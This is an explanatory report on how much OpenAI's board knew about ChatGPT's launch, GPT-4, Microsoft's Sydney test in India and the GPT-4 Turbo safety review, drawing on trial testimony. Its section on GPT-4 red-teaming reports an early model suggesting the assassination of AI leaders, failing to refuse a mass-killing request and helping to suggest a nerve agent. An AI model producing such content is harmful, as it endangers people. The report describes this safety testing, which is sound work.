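# What OpenAI's Board Knew About Its Unreleased Models: The 2023 Episode and Its Consequences

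## What was OpenAI's board supposed to oversee in 2023?

A nonprofit controls OpenAI, the San Francisco company that launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board of directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the public announcement, the board did so because Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board in doing its job (OpenAI, 2023). Twelve days later Altman was formally chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were gone. One of the three, Helen Toner, wrote as she left that the decision had been about the board's "ability to effectively supervise the company" (Toner, 2023).

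To judge that complaint one has to know what the board was there to supervise, and OpenAI's arrangement was an odd one.

### A nonprofit on top of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and that no existing legal form let them raise it while keeping the mission first. They created a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. OpenAI (2019) described the subsidiary as a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a preset limit and the nonprofit owned everything above it.

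OpenAI capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. A cap that high matters only if the company becomes extraordinarily valuable, which was the case its founders had in mind.

The paperwork for investors and employees opened with a large purple box of warnings. By signing, they accepted that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". In February 2023, OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the nonprofit could also override any for-profit interest, and could cancel what the company owed its shareholders if safety required it.

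The directors' duties followed from OpenAI's nonprofit status. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their care and loyalty to its mission, as David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained to a jury in 2026. According to the local newspaper Piedmont Exedra, he said that directors oversee the people who run the organization, and that one of their most important tasks is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. They may discharge a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. The side suing OpenAI paid Schizer $1,500 an hour as a witness, but this part of his testimony is ordinary nonprofit law.

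No outsider could vote the directors out. Bylaws from January 2016 let a majority of the board add or remove members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*. The nonprofit's "members" had the right to elect directors, but the members were the directors themselves. Microsoft, the biggest investor, had no vote. Fortune (2023) noted that investors with little formal say still have a lot of influence because they provide the capital. That influence showed in the days after Altman's dismissal, when employees threatened to resign, Microsoft offered to hire them, and by the following Tuesday OpenAI had agreed to take him back.

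The board was also responsible for deciding when OpenAI had "attained AGI", VentureBeat reported a few days before the dismissal, citing the company's own description of its structure. Microsoft's licenses covered only technology short of AGI, so Microsoft would have lost access to any system the board judged to be AGI. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something so operational, but he saw no legal obstacle. He added that corporate law generally makes directors oversee any issue that is important enough.

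A system could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI while only employees had access to it, because the definition does not mention release. To judge whether the company had reached AGI, the directors therefore needed to know about its most capable system, even if no customer had seen it.

### Who sat on the board

When ChatGPT launched, the board had nine members. Three worked at OpenAI, and the other six were independent directors, meaning they were not employees or managers of the company. The names come from OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022, an annual filing that American charities must make public, and the leaving dates come from the return for 2023.

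| Director | Position | Worked at OpenAI? | Left the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Yes | 19 November 2023 |
| Greg Brockman | President, and chair of the board | Yes | 19 November 2023 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Yes | 29 November 2023 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | No | Stayed |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | No | 29 November 2023 |
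| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at a Georgetown University research center on technology and security | No | 29 November 2023 |
| Reid Hoffman | Co-founder of LinkedIn, and an investor | No | 6 February 2023 |
| Shivon Zilis | Executive at Neuralink, one of Elon Musk's companies | No | 25 February 2023 |
| Will Hurd | Former Republican congressman | No | 31 May 2023 |

Some of these dates differ from those in the press. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023) placed Zilis's exit in March and reported Hurd's in July, so the press reports may have come some time after the departures. The return also lists Altman and Brockman as leaving the board on 19 November, two days after the announcement of their removal.

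Hoffman said publicly that he was leaving to avoid conflicts with his investments in other AI companies. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023) cited people familiar with the matter who said that Altman had asked him to leave and refused to change his mind. Hurd left to run for president. Zilis gave no public reason at the time.

OpenAI filled none of the three seats before November, which left a board of six: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner (the 2023 board from here on). Employees' share of the votes rose from a third on the board of nine to half on the board of six. In its dismissal announcement, OpenAI described the board as majority-independent, which was true of the four directors left after Altman and Brockman had gone but not of all six.

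The smaller board could also dismiss Altman with four votes, rather than the five a board of nine would have needed. Loeber argued in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, written the day after the firing, that the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. That may be right, but it assumes that they would have sided with Altman, and Zilis testified in 2026 that several incidents during her time on the board had made her worry about his candor.

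### Models, products, releases and internal use

The disputes about what these directors knew concern different kinds of things, and people often run them together under the name "ChatGPT".

A model is a trained system, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A product is the application people use, with a screen, rules and a price, built on one or more models. GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI made the same distinction in its 2023 tax return, which described making advanced language models available to the public "via the ChatGPT application".

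The model behind a product can change. ChatGPT launched on a model from the GPT-3.5 family, and in March 2023 OpenAI put GPT-4 behind the same application for paying users. A company can put a new model behind a product that looks the same, or launch a new product on a model it has had for months, so a director who has heard about the product may not know about the model, and vice versa.

A company releases a model or product by making it available to outside users. Before then the model is unreleased, but staff may already use it to write code or run research. Internal deployment means using an AI model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it.

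A director who misses the board papers can still learn about a public release from the news, though late. Internal deployment leaves no public trace, so a director who hears nothing about it from inside the company has almost no other way to find out.

OpenAI's formal safety review was also tied to release. According to trial coverage by Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB), separate from the board of directors, to review potentially risky models before they reached users. By that description, the DSB would not have reviewed a model that stayed inside the company.

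### How a part-time director learns anything

The outside directors had other jobs and were not paid for their board work in 2023. Both tax returns list each of them as working three hours a week for the nonprofit. That figure is probably a nominal estimate, since it is the same for every outside director, but at face value it comes to about 156 hours a year, or four working weeks. The same returns list Altman, Brockman and Sutskever as working 40 hours a week across the nonprofit and its companies.

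With that little time, directors depend on what other people tell them. Management writes the papers they read before a meeting, executives answer their questions at the meeting, and executives may brief them by phone or email between meetings. All of this information comes through the people the board is supposed to check. Directors can also talk to staff directly, but that depends on an employee knowing a director and being willing to go around the boss. OpenAI reported in its 2023 return that it had a written whistleblower policy, but the form asks only for a yes or a no, so the answer doesn't show whether complaints under the policy would have reached the directors.

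OpenAI's executives had unusually strong control over these channels. As Fortune noted, the chair normally decides when and where a board meets, and OpenAI's chair was Brockman, its president. The chief executive also sat on the board. McCauley had joined in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about a structure built to resist pressure from investors, according to Piedmont Exedra's report of her testimony, but that structure depended on the organization's leaders keeping the board informed.

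Some matters routinely reached the directors because they needed a vote. Zilis testified that she had voted to approve the 2023 contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion. She also described a proposal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. The two men's interests came before the board, and they did not vote. According to the 2023 tax return, the directors, in their capacity as members, had to approve the election of directors, changes to the governing documents and "certain material transactions". The list does not include product launches or new models. If it is a fair summary, the 2023 board could count on seeing a large contract but would hear about a new model only if an executive or another employee thought to mention it.

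Executives know things that the board overseeing them does not, which economists call an information asymmetry. Every board faces this to some degree. It was a greater problem for OpenAI's directors because their most distinctive power was deciding whether AGI had arrived, and only insiders could see the evidence for that.

### Timeline

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT.
- January 2023: Microsoft and OpenAI announce their new investment deal.
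- February 2023: Hoffman and Zilis leave the board.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 31 May 2023: Hurd leaves, which reduces the board to six.
- October 2023: Toner co-publishes a paper on AI safety that displeases Altman.
- 6 November 2023: OpenAI announces GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4.
- 17 November 2023: The board dismisses Altman and removes Brockman as chair.
- 19 November 2023: Emmett Shear becomes interim chief executive.
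- 21 November 2023: OpenAI agrees in principle to Altman's return and a new board.
- 22 November 2023: Reuters reports that staff had warned the board about an internal project called Q* ("Q-star").
- 29 November 2023: Altman is formally chief executive again; Bret Taylor and Larry Summers join D'Angelo on the board.
- 8 December 2023: Taylor, the new chair, announces in an update on OpenAI's website that the law firm WilmerHale will review the events.
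- 8 March 2024: OpenAI announces the end of the review, and Altman rejoins the board.
- 28 May 2024: Toner gives her first long interview about the dismissal, which Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired in bombshell*, reports the next day.
- August 2024: Elon Musk sues Altman and OpenAI in federal court.
- 27 December 2024: The board says that it is considering a new corporate structure, in a post by OpenAI (2024).
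- 28 October 2025: The nonprofit becomes the OpenAI Foundation and keeps control of the business, as Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announces.
- 6 May 2026: The jury in Musk v. Altman begins watching Toner's video deposition.
- 7 May 2026: The jury watches parts of McCauley's deposition.
- 12 May 2026: Altman testifies.

In Musk v. Altman, Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused its leaders of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which here meant using a charity for private profit (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). His case depended partly on whether the nonprofit still governed the company, so his lawyers asked former board members Toner, McCauley and Zilis, who answered under oath.

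## When did directors learn about ChatGPT?

Toner, McCauley and Zilis were all outside directors when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Each has testified that the board did not hear about the launch beforehand. Altman disputes Toner's memory of events, but in his public answer to her he did not claim that anyone had told the outside directors.

### The directors' accounts

Toner first gave her account, which was not under oath, on the podcast The TED AI Show on 28 May 2024. BNN Bloomberg (2024) quoted her as saying that "the board was not informed in advance" and that the directors found out about ChatGPT on Twitter.

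On 6 May 2026, the jury in Musk v. Altman watched a video of former director Helen Toner's deposition, sworn testimony recorded before the trial. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that Toner had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised that nobody had told her, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". She took this as a sign that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee the company.

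Business Insider reported the same testimony differently. In the passage in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, Toner first learned of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. The two versions may be compatible, since the video ran for about an hour and each reporter may have noted only part of her answer. Neither report gives the timing of the employee's question, but if it came before the launch, at least one outside director had a hint of the release in advance. In both versions, Toner heard the news from someone other than management.

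News reports also disagree about which product she meant. Local News Matters connected her remark about an uninformed board with the release of "ChatGPT-4", while The Verge and Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) connected it with ChatGPT. Local News Matters most likely confused ChatGPT with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

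Zilis testified in person earlier the same day. According to Robertson and colleagues, she said the whole board had expressed "extreme concern" about how "that whole massive thing" went ahead without anyone telling the directors. It was the first concern about Altman that she raised inside the company.

The directors probably objected in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when they could see how popular it was. Zilis's own words support this timing, since she was complaining about something that had happened without them, and nobody would have called ChatGPT "massive" before it had any users. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* could be read to mean that the directors objected while OpenAI was still preparing the release, in which case they must have known about it beforehand.

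Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy pressed her on differences between her testimony and her earlier deposition, and remarked sarcastically on her "long-lost memories". But according to Local News Matters, Eddy's challenges concerned Musk's plans and OpenAI's structure rather than ChatGPT. Zilis left the board before it dismissed Altman, so unlike Toner and McCauley, she does not have to defend a decision to fire him. She sent him a message of support after the dismissal.

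The jury saw parts of McCauley's deposition on 7 May. According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026), she too said that Altman had failed to tell the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT. Shopifreaks is an e-commerce newsletter reporting second-hand, so its summary adds only a little evidence.

That makes three of the six outside directors in November 2022. None of these reports includes an account from the other three, D'Angelo, Hoffman and Hurd.

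### OpenAI's answer

Altman replied to Toner two days after the podcast came out, when he appeared by video at a United Nations conference in Geneva. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, asked him whether the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Altman said that he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection, according to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024). He did not want to go through her claims line by line. An Associated Press report, published by SecurityWeek as *OpenAI’s Altman Sidesteps Questions About Governance, Johansson at UN AI Summit*, confirms this.

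He gave some reasons. OpenAI had called ChatGPT a "low-key research preview" at the time and had not expected what followed. The model behind it, GPT-3.5, had been available for about eight months. OpenAI had long since finished training GPT-4 and was working out how to release it gradually. It had also discussed its release plans with the board at length.

Altman's defense is stronger than it may sound. If he is right, the directors knew roughly which models OpenAI had and how it planned to release them, but not the date on which it would add a chat interface to the older, weaker one. Nobody now asks whether the board heard in advance about experiments that failed. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, an online essay that tests her claims one at a time, similarly argues that the story sounds damning because ChatGPT became so popular, which everyone agrees was unexpected.

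Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, and fellow director Larry Summers made the same defense in The Economist. They were replying to an article in which Toner and McCauley had stood by their decision to dismiss Altman, as The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported. Taylor and Summers described ChatGPT as a modest research release built on a model that was already available. They also called Altman "highly forthcoming", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). But both men joined the board a year after the launch, so they can vouch for how Altman treated them but have no first-hand knowledge of what he told their predecessors.

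None of this contradicts Toner's central claim. Altman said the company had discussed "a release plan" with the board, but he did not say that the plan included ChatGPT. Thompson had also mentioned Toner's broader criticism of OpenAI's oversight in the same question, so Altman may have been disagreeing mainly with that. The essay concluded that he appeared to accept the point about ChatGPT.

Altman testified under oath on 12 May 2026. He told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings", according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge that he also said he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Neither report mentions him discussing ChatGPT's launch.

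The verdict does not help decide between the accounts. The jury sided with OpenAI in less than two hours, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late. Jurors could accept that argument without deciding what the directors knew in 2022.

### How small was the launch?

The claim that the model was already available is mostly true. Since March 2022, a service had let developers' software send text to GPT-3.5 and get text back. OpenAI then adapted the model for conversation. Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee quoted in the essay, described the result as "much more aligned" and safer. On this evidence, the launch did not give the public a more dangerous model than the one already on sale.

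The product was new, however, because from 30 November anyone could open a web page and talk to the model without programming or going through a developer. Altman saw some of the significance of that. In launch-day posts reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, he called ChatGPT "an early demo" and "very much a research release", but predicted that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal".

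Still, there is strong evidence that OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be a hit. Willison quotes a February 2023 Forbes report that Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot in the fall of 2022 to work on more specialized tools, then changed their minds in November after those tools failed to catch on inside the company. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told Forbes.

Employees seem to have expected just as little. According to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) reproduced, some of them bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million users in five days. Many employees who were not directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not realize ChatGPT had launched. John Schulman, one of the people who built it, told MIT Technology Review that his Twitter feed filled up with screenshots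 in the following days. Toner says she found out about ChatGPT by seeing screenshots on Twitter.

All this makes it unlikely that anyone set out to hide ChatGPT from the board. Managers have little reason to conceal a product they expect to be minor. They had also revived the project only weeks earlier, so the board may not have met between the decision and the launch.

But the same evidence shows a weakness in the "research preview" defense. If executives tell directors only about the launches they expect to matter, the directors won't hear about the ones whose importance the executives underestimate. In this case, even the highest guess in the betting pool was too low by a factor of ten. Some of the safety staff also missed the launch, which is not reassuring.

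### Would an ordinary board expect to hear?

OpenAI's directors have complained that nobody told them about ChatGPT, but they have not said that they should have voted on it. Most boards do not approve individual products, and a chief executive at an ordinary software company who left a free experimental demo out of a board update would have been careless at worst. OpenAI's directors had more reason to expect a mention, because their job was to judge whether the company was bringing AI to the public in a way that served its mission.

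On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT's launch, Altman sent the board an email that gives some idea of what he thought directors should hear about. The email came out in Musk v. Altman, and Willison (2026) posted an extract. Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to release it soon, before its rival Stability or someone else released a similar one. He added that the board would discuss OpenAI's open-source strategy further at its next meeting.

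So Altman did sometimes tell directors about a release in advance. The email also weakens the argument that ChatGPT's technology was too familiar to mention. GPT-3 dated from 2020 and was less capable than GPT-3.5, yet Altman thought a new model of that standard was worth raising. The October plan was more obviously a matter for the board, because OpenAI could take ChatGPT offline at any time but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Still, Altman described that plan in a few sentences, and he could have told the board about ChatGPT just as briefly in November.

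### The directors who did know

When the former directors say that "the board" did not know, they must mean its outside members, because the other three of its nine directors appear to have known. Altman announced ChatGPT himself. Brockman, the chair, evidently knew too, since he told Forbes what he and his colleagues had thought of the chatbot internally. Sutskever was chief scientist and very probably knew.

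Toner drew a conclusion about Altman from the board's ignorance, but he was not the only director who could have told her. Brockman, the chair, could have, and so could Sutskever, if he knew. By Toner's own account, Sutskever started the conversations that led to Altman's removal a year later. If all three knew and none of them told the rest of the board, the simplest explanation is that nobody was responsible for doing so.

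Altman made a similar remark about the board in general at Davos in January 2024. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's board was 'sort of just neglected'* (Chan and Keaten, 2024) reports that he said OpenAI had known its board was too small and lacked experience, but that "we sort of just neglected it". He was talking about 2023, when the board had shrunk to six, so the remark is only indirect evidence about ChatGPT's launch the year before.

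The outside directors also bear some of the responsibility. If the whole board was as concerned as Zilis testified, it could have required management to give notice of every public launch from then on. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* argues that the ChatGPT episode would be clear misconduct only if Altman had broken a rule or expectation set by the board, and notes that none has become public. That standard is a little generous to Altman, since a chief executive can keep a board poorly informed without breaking any rule. But evidence of such a rule or expectation, such as a board minute or an email from before November 2022 asking for notice of launches, would make the directors' case much stronger.

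Hetzner reported that on the podcast Toner gave the ChatGPT launch as one example of a decision that management had not shared with the directors in advance, and that she disputed speculation that a technological advance had frightened them into firing Altman. She has not claimed that Altman hid a dangerous model behind the name ChatGPT. OpenAI did have a more powerful model, GPT-4, in November 2022, but the public could not yet use it.

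## What did directors know about GPT-4 and its safety reviews?

OpenAI was sharing GPT-4 privately with selected customers by August 2022, and Microsoft also had it that summer, but the public release did not come until 14 March 2023. For about seven months, the outside directors knew only what OpenAI's staff or one of the few outsiders with access chose to tell them about the model. They had also missed ChatGPT's launch, but they could read about it the next day.

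### What one director had seen

One of those outsiders, Nathan Labenz, did take his worries to a director. His essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, published days after the dismissal, describes how he came to test GPT-4 and what happened when he went to the board.

Labenz's company, Waymark, was an OpenAI customer, and OpenAI emailed him access to the model one evening in August 2022. Within hours he was using it in place of a search engine. He asked whether he could help with safety testing and joined OpenAI's "red team", a group that tries to make a system misbehave so its developer can fix the problems before release. He says he spent 80 hours a week on this work for the next two months.

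OpenAI had trained the first version Labenz tested to be as helpful as possible, whatever the request. When he played the part of a radical who wanted to slow AI down, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. OpenAI later gave the testers a version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but that version failed to refuse when Labenz asked it how to kill as many people as possible.

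He told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4 because he thought the good would far outweigh the bad. He also said that OpenAI did not have the model under control and that the next generation might be too dangerous to release. When he asked whether OpenAI had set any conditions for releasing GPT-4, it would not tell him.

Friends in AI safety research suggested that Labenz talk to the board. The director he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard it was strong, but had never used it. She was confident she could get access if she wanted it. Labenz does not name her, but he writes "her", and the only women on the board at the time were Toner, McCauley and Zilis.

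Another tester then told OpenAI about Labenz's conversations, and OpenAI removed Labenz from the red team for talking to people outside the company. When the director looked into his concerns, OpenAI's staff told her not to trust him. In his paraphrase, she thanked him and said she would handle the matter in-house. OpenAI had a fair reason to be annoyed with a tester who discussed an unreleased model with his friends, but the director checked a warning from outside the company by asking the company's own staff.

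All of this rests on Labenz's memory of events a year earlier, and his later retelling on the 80,000 Hours podcast isn't independent confirmation. The Financial Times' *OpenAI’s red team* (2023) does support his description of the testing. It reports that OpenAI hired about 50 academics and experts to probe the model over six months. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, used it to suggest a new nerve agent. Labenz put the number of testers at about 30, perhaps because he saw only some of them. By either count, dozens of outsiders had used GPT-4 while at least one board member had only watched someone else use it.

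A demonstration is a poor substitute for access because the presenter chooses the prompts, and Labenz found the model's worst behavior by choosing his own. But OpenAI had not shut the director out, since she believed she could have gotten a login by asking. "I blame everyone here," Labenz wrote. He thought she should have tried the model, and that Altman may have failed to make clear how much it mattered.

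The board may have underestimated GPT-4 even if Altman hid nothing. Labenz was surprised by how unsure OpenAI's staff were about the model. In a customer interview, they asked him whether it could be useful for knowledge work, and they doubted it would break through where earlier models had not. If they were that uncertain, they could easily have undersold GPT-4 to the board too.

Labenz's story also fits with Altman's statement in Geneva in 2024 that OpenAI had discussed its release plans with the board at length. The directors could have known that GPT-4 was capable and would be released, but still have had little idea how well OpenAI could control it, because they needed the safety reviews' findings to judge that.

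### The Deployment Safety Board

The DSB, a joint body set up by OpenAI and Microsoft, was responsible for the formal review. Microsoft described it to the British government in a document that AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* dates to 26 October 2023. The two companies had established the DSB's processes in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to be reviewed before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which would cover Microsoft building the model into one of its own products. The reviewers' work included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft said the companies had put several models through this process, including GPT-4.

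Whether a model needed DSB review depended on its capability, so an updated version of a model the DSB had already reviewed might or might not need a new review. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo began with a disagreement about who had decided whether it needed one.

The DSB's name has caused a lot of confusion. Witnesses and reporters often shorten it to "the safety board" or just "the board", so a sentence about what "the board" approved or ignored may not be about the directors.

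### Three features, one approval

The most serious claim about GPT-4 is that Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reported this in March 2025, in an excerpt from her book about OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, and *OpenAI #12*, which includes the blogger Zvi's list of the article's main points, repeat the claim, but both took it from Hagey, so neither independently confirms it.

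The complaint about ChatGPT was that Altman had left something out, which a busy chief executive can do unintentionally. The claim here is that, a few months before GPT-4's release, he told the directors something specific and false about a safety review. This should also be the easiest claim to check, because the DSB must have kept some record of its approvals and the minutes of the board meeting might show what Altman said. Neither summary reproduces any such document.

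Toner had made a more general charge in May 2024. The South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman* reported that she accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. That is consistent with Hagey's report, but Toner may well have been Hagey's source, in which case the claim still depends on her word. Altman could also have made an honest mistake, for example if he thought the other two approvals had come through.

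Even an honest mistake by Altman would have been a problem for the directors, because they had apparently been relying on him to tell them what the DSB had decided. They found out about this one only because Toner learned more than Altman had told them.

### The test in India

Microsoft tested a chatbot, code-named Sydney, on users in India long before it launched one worldwide. In February 2023 it told Semafor that the chat feature was based on "earlier models" and that testing in India had begun in late 2020. Sydney became notorious that month for telling a New York Times columnist that it was in love with him, but Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered it months earlier.

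Some employees believed that Microsoft had put GPT-4 behind Sydney by then, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke to The New York Times in June 2024 for a report that the NZ Herald republished. Colleagues had told him that Microsoft ran the test in 2022 without the DSB's approval. He said the DSB learned of the test from a series of reports about Bing's odd behavior with users, and even then let Microsoft go ahead with a wider launch.

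Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. But Microsoft has since confirmed that they did use GPT-4, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). The article does not quote the confirmation, but there is also sworn testimony.

Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team studying the risks of very capable AI, as a witness on 7 May 2026. She testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). She did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", so that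 people could rely on it to follow its own safety processes.

Her view of the risk deserves some weight, because a witness on Musk's side would be unlikely to play down the danger unless she believed what she was saying. OpenAI's lawyers also got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI, but this has little bearing on what happened in India.

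Zvi takes the test more seriously than Campbell does. He argues that records of Sydney's behavior entered the training data of later models and may have affected them permanently. But the conversations that made Sydney famous happened after the public launch in February 2023, so any such effect probably came mostly from the launch. A more obvious problem is that Microsoft launched the chatbot despite the early warning, in the reports from India, of how it would behave.

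The directors learned about the test from an employee, not from Altman, according to an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. As McCauley was leaving a meeting, the employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing the board. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that it "was kind of completely ignored".

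This scene closely resembles one in Business Insider's report of Toner's testimony, in which an employee asked another director whether the board knew about the release of ChatGPT. The New Yorker calls the model in India "an early version of ChatGPT", so the two reports may describe the same conversation. If they do, the employee was asking about the model in India, and Business Insider's report is not evidence that any outside director had a hint of ChatGPT's launch in advance.

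How much of this was Altman's fault depends on what he knew. Microsoft ran the test. According to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker article, OpenAI advised against it, but OpenAI's leadership did not know about it at the time. Both can be true if the advice came from more junior staff, or if "leadership" here means the directors. Hagey and The New Yorker both treat Altman's silence to the board as a failure to disclose, which implies that he knew about the test by the time of the briefings, but none of these accounts gives the date he learned of it.

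The directors had good reason to want to know about the test, whatever Altman knew about it. OpenAI's largest investor had tried an unreleased model on members of the public without the review the two companies had agreed on. TechCrunch described the incident as one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

### GPT-4 Turbo

The second incident came about a year later and concerned a different model, GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board dismissed Altman. People easily confuse it with the test in India because both involved a version of GPT-4, the DSB and a possible missing review. The review of GPT-4 Turbo, however, seems to have taken place.

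*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports on Mira Murati's video deposition, which the jury watched on 6 May 2026. Murati said that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman told her the company's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, he had been telling the truth.

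Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found what she called "misalignment" between his account and Altman's. As a precaution, she had the model go through the DSB anyway. Peters does not name the model, but *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* credits The New Yorker with identifying it as GPT-4 Turbo.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo gave the jury a different version. According to Piedmont Exedra, he asked the nonprofit expert David Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was answering a hypothetical question, and Murati's account contradicts one of its two assumptions, though she is the main witness for the other.

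The independent directors read about the dispute in a memo that Sutskever wrote for them before the dismissal. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned Sutskever about that section in a deposition on 1 October 2025, and his answers helped the defense. He said that all the screenshots in it had come from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there, though he said that "back then, I thought I knew it".

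Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view. He said he had not, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He added that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

The memo does not corroborate Murati's account, because Sutskever was repeating what she had told and shown him. He also accused a chief executive of lying about a lawyer's opinion without asking the lawyer, which doesn't reflect well on him. But Eddy's questions weakened Murati's account much less, because she had spoken to both the chief executive and the lawyer, and she gave her answer under oath.

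According to Zvi, Hagey's article included a denial by Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, that he had exempted the model. This may be another account of the same exchange with Murati. Kwon stayed at OpenAI and is now its chief strategy officer, so he would have little to gain from contradicting Altman. All of these accounts give his opinion secondhand.

Even if Kwon never exempted the model, Altman may not have lied. He could have misunderstood Kwon or taken a casual remark as a decision. Murati could testify that the two men's accounts differed, but not to what Altman believed when he spoke to her. She did think this was part of a pattern, and testified that she was concerned about Altman telling one person one thing and someone else "completely the opposite". According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, she answered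 "Not always" when a lawyer asked whether she had found Altman candid with her by the fall of 2023. Such a pattern makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely, though people who speak carelessly also contradict themselves.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. It was a newer version of a model that the DSB had already examined, and the review rules depended on a model's capability. Zvi, a critic of Altman, thought that skipping the DSB would not have been crazy, but that misrepresenting the lawyer's opinion was unacceptable.

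Altman made the disputed statement to Murati, not to the directors, so it is only indirect evidence of how he treated the board. It mattered to the directors because they depended on him for the same kind of information. If he had given his chief technology officer a wrong account of a safety review, they could not assume that his accounts to them were right. McCauley said in her deposition that the directors' main way of overseeing the company was "being called into question" because they could not trust that what they were hearing allowed them to make informed decisions.

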